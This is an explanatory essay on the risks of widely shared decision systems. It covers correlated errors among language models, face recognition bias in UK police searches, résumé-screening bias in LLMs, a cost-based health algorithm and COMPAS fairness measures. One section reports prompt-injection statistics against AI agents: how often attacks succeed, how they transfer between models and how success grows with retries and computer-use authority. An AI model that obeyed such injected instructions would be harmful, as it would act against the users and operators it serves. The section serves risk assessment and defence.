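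Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's own staff rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A vendor's algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. The excellent candidate gets a job 70% + 15% = 85% of the time.
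- If both firms use their own staff, the first firm picks the excellent candidate 60% of the time. When it misses, the second firm has a 70% chance: 60% because its staff rank that candidate first, plus half of the 20% in which they rank the candidate second, since the first firm has already hired the person at the top. The total is 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

Neither firm gains by being the only one to give up the algorithm. Against a competitor that uses it, a firm gets the excellent candidate 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own staff. If both firms used their own staff, each would get that candidate 44% of the time.

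The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, sharing an algorithm gives better results once it ranks the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time. The theorem shows that a loss is possible, not that it is large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

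### Different models, same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several vendors may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

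Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many separate opinions a panel of models is really worth:

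effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A group of k models is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human annotators were more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three datasets.

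Even these correlations can understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available that June. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a legal test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often didn't choose it.

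### Attackers' incentives

An attacker can gain more from the same work when a product is widely used. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop and earns an average of $2 from each user it reaches. The attacker would lose $10,000 on a system with 5,000 users but make nearly $2 million on one with a million users.

An attack may also work on products it was not written for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which studied an earlier competition, found that most attacks were specific to a particular task and model, but a significant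 minority worked on several with minimal changes.

Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, so they can keep trying. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks beat an older Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some defences hold however often the attacker repeats the same kind of trick. The formula also ignores that an operator can limit the number of tries or block the account.

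### What the system is allowed to do

The harm an error does depends on what the system is authorized to do. Suppose a model reads 100,000 invoices a year, each for $5,000, and gets the payee wrong on ten of them. If it only drafts the payments and a clerk catches nine of the errors, the company loses $5,000. If it is an agent that pays the invoices itself, the company loses $50,000. Some actions are also hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential one to a stranger.

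Giving a model more authority can also expose it more to attack. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 recorded no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

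Commenting on a test in which 6,000 attacks failed, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying a system where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Attackers of the same skill might also succeed with more attempts. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, using the standard rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 500 successes.

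### When outputs become data

Suppose two groups of benefit claimants commit fraud at the same rate, in 5% of claims. In the first year, investigators happen to check 80 claims from group A and 120 from group B, finding four frauds in A and six in B. The agency then uses a model to send investigators wherever the records show the most fraud. All 200 checks in the second year go to group B and uncover ten more frauds, so the records now show 4 frauds in A and 16 in B. Each year, the new data seem to confirm the model's choice. In this example, the agency could discover the mistake by dividing frauds by checks, which gives 5% for both groups. Real claims differ in many ways, so the agency would need to keep checking some at random.

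Wide use makes such a loop harder to notice, because fewer decisions come from outside it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept a version of this worry about hiring. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate, so employers learn little about how others would have performed. If employers used several algorithms, one might select a candidate the others would have rejected. A loop can also form without anyone retraining a model, through the effects of decisions on people's lives. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment lowers a person's chance of later interviews.

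There is little evidence that language models' errors spread to human judgment. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made highly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions (r = 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters). Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than could be explained by both being closer to the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

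### The case for central systems

Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument that monoculture shuts more people out of work, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job however many algorithms the firms use. When the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up. The example of ten employers all rejecting the same person doesn't account for firms moving down the ranking in this way.

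That is a good answer where the number of places is fixed. It doesn't help someone whose face an identity check fails to recognise, or whose benefit claim a fraud model flags, because turning one person away doesn't open a place for another. Loans are in between, since lenders can lend more or less.

Monoculture can help some applicants. In a simulated job market by Kim and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because top-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from. People who were able to send out many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending thirty applications instead of one made getting a job about twice as likely under a single model, but seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

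A central system is also easier to measure and correct. Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same applicants across employers only because one vendor, pymetrics, held the records. But finding bias also depends on choosing the right measure. US regulators check whether any group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. When the pymetrics data was pooled across positions, every racial group passed, but Black applicants fell below that threshold, by a statistically significant margin, in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. These disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and outsiders could check the results only because the company agreed to share its data.

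A vendor can deliver a fix to everyone who uses its system faster than any employer could retrain thousands of recruiters, but a bad update would spread just as fast. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and to zero in 129 browser tests.

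Human decisions can be biased and opaque too, as those of the selectors at St George's probably were. In the experiment with made-up applications, which mixed human and automated screening, employers discriminated against people with distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions. Human errors can also be correlated. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same skin images more often than models did, but only the models' results became more alike on darker skin.

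Human review can remove many errors if reviewers have time and are willing to disagree with the system. A reviewer who catches 95% of 1,000 false matches leaves 50, but needs 250 hours at 15 minutes per match. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, which Bommasani and colleagues considered too many for people to review. Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper but less reliable than it seems. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

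### When scale raises or lowers total harm

A simple formula brings most of these considerations together:

total harm = N × p × (1 − c) × L

- N is the number of decisions.
- p is the share that are wrong.
- c is the share of errors that someone catches in time.
- L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.

In a hypothetical agency, staff make 100,000 decisions a year and get 5% wrong. Appeals catch half of the errors, and each remaining error costs someone $200, for a total of $500,000. The agency then buys a system that gets only 2% wrong. Appeals now catch just 20% of errors, because people find the decisions harder to challenge, but the total falls to $320,000. If decisions become so cheap that the agency makes 400,000 of them a year, the total rises to $1.28 million. Above about 156,000 decisions a year, the system's errors cost more in total than the staff's did. A full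 comparison would also count the benefits of the extra decisions, which may be worth more than the added harm.

Scale therefore lowers total harm when the system makes uncaught errors less often than the people it replaces and the number of decisions doesn't grow enough to cancel the gain. Attackers can raise p after the agency has measured it, especially if they can retry freely, and a feedback loop can make p look lower than it is. Giving an agent more authority raises L. Sharing one model across institutions that have no fixed number of places to fill also raises L, because a person's tenth refusal usually does more harm than their first.

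## Controlled tests of products in use for bias

The p in that formula is an average over everyone. To measure it for each group, testers need cases whose right answers they already know, and everyday records seldom contain enough of them. Testers therefore prepare their own inputs, run them through the product and compare the results by group.

To test face recognition, testers collect photographs of people whose identity and group they know, and count the mistakes for each group. Hiring software is different because nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well. Testers can instead submit the same résumé twice and change only the name, so that any consistent difference in the results comes from the name. Researchers used this method on employers when they sent 83,000 made-up applications to large US companies.

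Because testers control the inputs, they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in a product's results. But the inputs they choose may be unlike the ones that police or employers submit.

### Early tests of face products

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM), compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

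IBM and Microsoft said they had improved their products, and IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own test of a new version. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the original test and found error rates for the same group of 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. They also tested Amazon, which the first study had left out, and found a rate of 31.4%. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a face, and that the researchers had used an old version of its product. The first objection was fair, because a product that is bad at guessing gender can still be good at telling two people apart.

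*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, 2019), from the US standards agency NIST, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times as high in some groups as in others. These rates were often highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, but several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, so the differences were not inevitable. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no measurable gap in false matches. Amazon had not submitted its product, which it said was incompatible with the test.

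Even accurate facial recognition algorithms can have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites research on the system that performed best as of March 2025. Its false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Those are two extreme groups, and the ratio doesn't show how often false matches occurred in either one.

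### The test of Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested a facial recognition program by the company Cognitec that police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's (Britain's interior ministry) *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar custody photographs.

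The laboratory used existing pictures of 401 volunteers. Most came from acting agencies, and the rest were police cadets under 18. For the database, it used about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, so a correct match was possible. In another 3,914, it contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false.

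With no match threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of wrong people when the person isn't in the database. The table gives the results per 1,000 searches at five thresholds.

| Match threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
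| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 | 62 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 | 268 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for people aged 42 or over (0.1%).

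The campaign group Liberty has told Parliament that at certain settings the software is 100 times more likely to return a false match for an Asian face than for a White one, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary. That ratio is 4.0% divided by 0.04%. The 0.04% probably comes from a single false match, since the 168 White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, and one more false match would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The existence of a gap is much more certain than its size. If White people had the same false match rate as Asian and Black people, a difference this large would turn up by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

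Ratios can also mislead about which setting is fairer. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the ratio of Black to White false match rates from more than 100 to 4.4, but it widens the difference between them from 55 false matches per 1,000 searches to 394.

Setting the threshold at 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test but created a gap between racial groups in true matches. The program found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. A missed match mostly hurts the investigation and the victim of the crime, whereas a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

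### Who bears a false match

A false match puts at risk someone whose custody photograph looks like the submitted picture. The person in the picture is not harmed, since the police still don't know who they are. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the harm also depends on whose pictures the police submit.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated what would happen if those pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the people wrongly returned as the top match, but only 7% of the arrests in the calculation. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests, and White men 29%, against 69%. Far fewer Black women would be at risk than in the balanced test, where they made up 37% of these false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of pictures can matter more than the software's own bias. That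 is true of the totals, but when police do search for a Black woman, the rarity of such searches does not protect Black women whose pictures are in the database.

### What the test left out

The volunteers' pictures were much better than most pictures used as evidence of a crime. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most volunteers faced the camera. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that face recognition does worse on poor security footage and on old or low-resolution custody photographs. Similarity scores change with picture quality, so a threshold of 0.8 may work quite differently on a blurred face. The laboratory warned that police may need to adjust the threshold to the kind of picture they use.

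The real database is also about 105 times as large as the one in the test, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of producing a false match, a false positive identification rate of 2.7% against 180,000 photographs would become 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁵ ≈ 94% against 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, because comparisons are not independent and some programs adjust their scores to the size of the database. Even the result at 0.9, zero false matches in 3,914 searches, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, which would grow to 8% by the same calculation.

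The laboratory deliberately tested only the list of candidates. In practice, a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then checks the match and looks for other evidence. They probably reject many false matches, but the program has picked out the people who are easiest to confuse with the suspect. Nobody has published how many false matches reviewers let through, or whether they are equally accurate for every group.

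### How the police chose a threshold

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament. The public did not learn of them until December 2025. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) uses police documents to reconstruct what happened between those dates.

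Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained about getting too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The police had a real reason to object, since a search that returns nothing can't help catch anyone. But these were only possible matches, and some may have been wrong. In the laboratory, even going from no threshold to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers', most of the lost matches must have been false, but if they were much worse, the higher threshold may have discarded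 many correct matches too. Police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches, but nothing Wilding and Boffey quote from the documents mentions such a check.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias. Judging by the laboratory test, the answer depends largely on image quality. With good images and a threshold of 0.85, the system found 97.4% of true matches and returned a false match in only 0.2% of the other searches.

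### Disclosure and the official reply

Jones told Parliament that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation about new laws for the technology.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had found out only the week before. Its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The ICO has since audited individual police forces, and one audit covered Leicestershire's searches of stored images (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

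Local officials who oversee the police were blunter, writing in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) that police had apparently been using the technology without adequate safeguards. They accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to "luck" than "design".

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office said that at the police's setting, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, and at 0.85 it was 97.4%. The police were therefore probably using a setting at which the gaps in false matches are large, although the Home Office described the bias as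 arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

Its main defence was that people make the decisions. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other support before they act. The police also reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. When a member of Parliament asked for an estimate of how many people the police had misidentified because of the bias, Jones (2026) described these safeguards again in a second answer, titled *Police*, but gave no number. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though POST links the technology to one in January 2026.

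Human review is a safeguard, but its strength depends on what the reviewers do. CaraComp reports that the inspectorate found cases in which officers relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Police also didn't always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The two counts may not cover the same systems, so the rise doesn't prove that anyone lowered the threshold.

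### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in much the same way. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones for any group. Cognitec's program never did both at the same setting. The earlier cautions about picture quality and database size apply to this test too.

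According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the algorithm "can be used" at settings with no significant variation between groups. Cognitec's program also had a setting with no false matches, and the police chose not to keep a stricter threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed the wording and asked in March 2026 whether police would have to use the unbiased settings. A few days later, Jones (2026) explained in a third answer, *Police*, that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets one for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

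Jones also said that police would try out the new service "in the coming months", before any decision to introduce it nationally. The committee inferred that forces were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot. In November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised legislation and an independent oversight body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to publish the threshold or justify changing it.

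### Matched résumés and language models

Experiments with matched résumés have found bias in language models too, but in conflicting directions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 made-up résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change a candidate's chances of an interview by about one to three percentage points.

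*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models by giving them a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asking which candidate was better. Each test was repeated with the names swapped, so that neither sex had the better CV overall. Across 70 professions and 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored each CV separately, the difference between the sexes was negligible. Having to choose between two nearly equal candidates seems to turn a tiny preference into a noticeable one.

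In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in plainer tests but failed here. Removing names would not have been enough either, because the models could infer race from details such as the college a candidate attended.

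An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) used three document-embedding models to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%.

| Experiment | What the model did | Sex it favoured | Race it favoured |
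|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Scored one résumé at a time | Women | White over Black, among men |
| Rozado | Chose between two CVs | Women | Not tested |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decided whom to interview | Women | Black |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés by similarity | Men, more often than women | White |

One possible explanation is that companies train chatbots to avoid discrimination against women and minorities, and that this training sometimes overshoots. Embedding models usually get no such training, so they may keep more of the associations in their source text. This doesn't explain why An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in chatbots similar to those Karvonen and Marks tested. The studies also used different tasks, names and instructions, any of which might be responsible. A claim that "AI favours women" or "AI favours White applicants" is therefore too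 general to be much use to an employer with one particular tool.

The significance of a gap also depends on how competitive the job is. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 47% of another, the second group's rate is 94% of the first's, which passes US regulators' four-fifths test. If the rates for a more competitive job are 10% and 7%, the same three-point gap gives a ratio of 70%, which fails.

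### How close these experiments come to real hiring

An employer who pastes two CVs into a chatbot and asks which is better does almost exactly what Rozado did. Commercial hiring software is harder to judge because a vendor may remove names, add its own instructions, filter applicants by qualification first, or use no résumés at all, as pymetrics did with its games. All four experiments tested models rather than a vendor's finished product, although the ranking method that Wilson and Caliskan tested is a plausible part of a tool that searches a large pool of applicants. The experiments are therefore good evidence about models that people use, but weaker evidence about products such as those of Workday, which faces a US discrimination lawsuit over its screening software.

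The experiment with 83,000 applications reached employers' real systems, but it could not separate the software's decisions from those of the staff. To do that, a researcher would need to run matched résumés through the vendor's product with an employer's settings, which requires the cooperation of the vendor or the employer. Models also change often, so a result from 2025 may describe a model that the vendor has already replaced.

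Most of these experiments also leave out the recruiter who reads the model's recommendation. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

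## What outcome records reveal about decision systems

Researchers can study how a product performs once deployed by comparing the scores it gave people with what later happened to them. They might compare a hospital's risk scores with patients' later diagnoses, or a court's with later arrests. Because these cases come from actual use, researchers don't have to guess whether they resemble ordinary ones, as they would with inputs chosen for a controlled test.

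Researchers can compare groups in two ways. They can test calibration by checking whether people with the same score had the same outcomes in each group. Or they can start from the outcome and check, for example, how many of the people in each group who committed no further crime had a high score. A system can pass one comparison and fail the other. Both comparisons also depend on records of the outcome that matters, which researchers did not have in the American health care case.

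### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

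The algorithm scored patients on a year of insurance claims, including their diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not their race. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile to the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Among patients who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

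The explanation was the algorithm's target, which was how much a patient would cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including practical barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

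Routine checks would probably have missed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have cleared the model, since cost is easy to measure and a reliable guide to how much care people use. Comparing selection rates would not have helped either, because the system appeared to favor Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those above the automatic cutoff. They were so much sicker that their share should have been even higher.

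Removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients, but the size of the increase is less certain than the study's best-known figure suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, using a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, information that no model has in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

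| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, and the new model still identified many of the expensive patients. That increase is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve in practice than the increase from 17.7% to 46.5%.

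The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the algorithm's maker as Optum. The company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that hospitals also relied on other information and above all on doctors' expertise. Their study had already tested that defence and found that doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

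Two New York State officials then wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to warn it against biased results, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million Americans, but the study examined only one such tool. The study is strong evidence of bias in ordinary use, but because it did not follow the patients who missed a place, it provides little evidence of how much anyone's health suffered.

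### Two verdicts on COMPAS

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Some courts elsewhere consulted it in sentencing, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed in State v. Loomis.

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records and looked for a new arrest within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The table covers the Black and White defendants with two years of records. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk.

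| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those not rearrested) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those rearrested) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (rearrested, among those flagged) | 63% | 59% |

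ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged as their White counterparts. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it sorted defendants of both races correctly at about the same rate, a measure closer to the one in the last row. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

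Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested the calibration claim on ProPublica's data and found that the scores were well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. The scores were not calibrated by sex, however. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so the score was unfair to women by the developer's own standard. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

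*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why no score can meet both standards

Chouldechova showed that four quantities in tables like this one are tied together:

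FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags.

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. Correctly flagged reoffenders make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each right one, gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − p converts this to a share of the people who do not reoffend.

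Suppose that, in each of two groups, a score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

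To give both groups a false positive rate of 40% without missing more reoffenders, the score would have to flag 280 of the 700 people in group B who do not reoffend. Only 180 of the 460 people flagged in that group, or 39%, would then be reoffenders, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for a defendant from group B.

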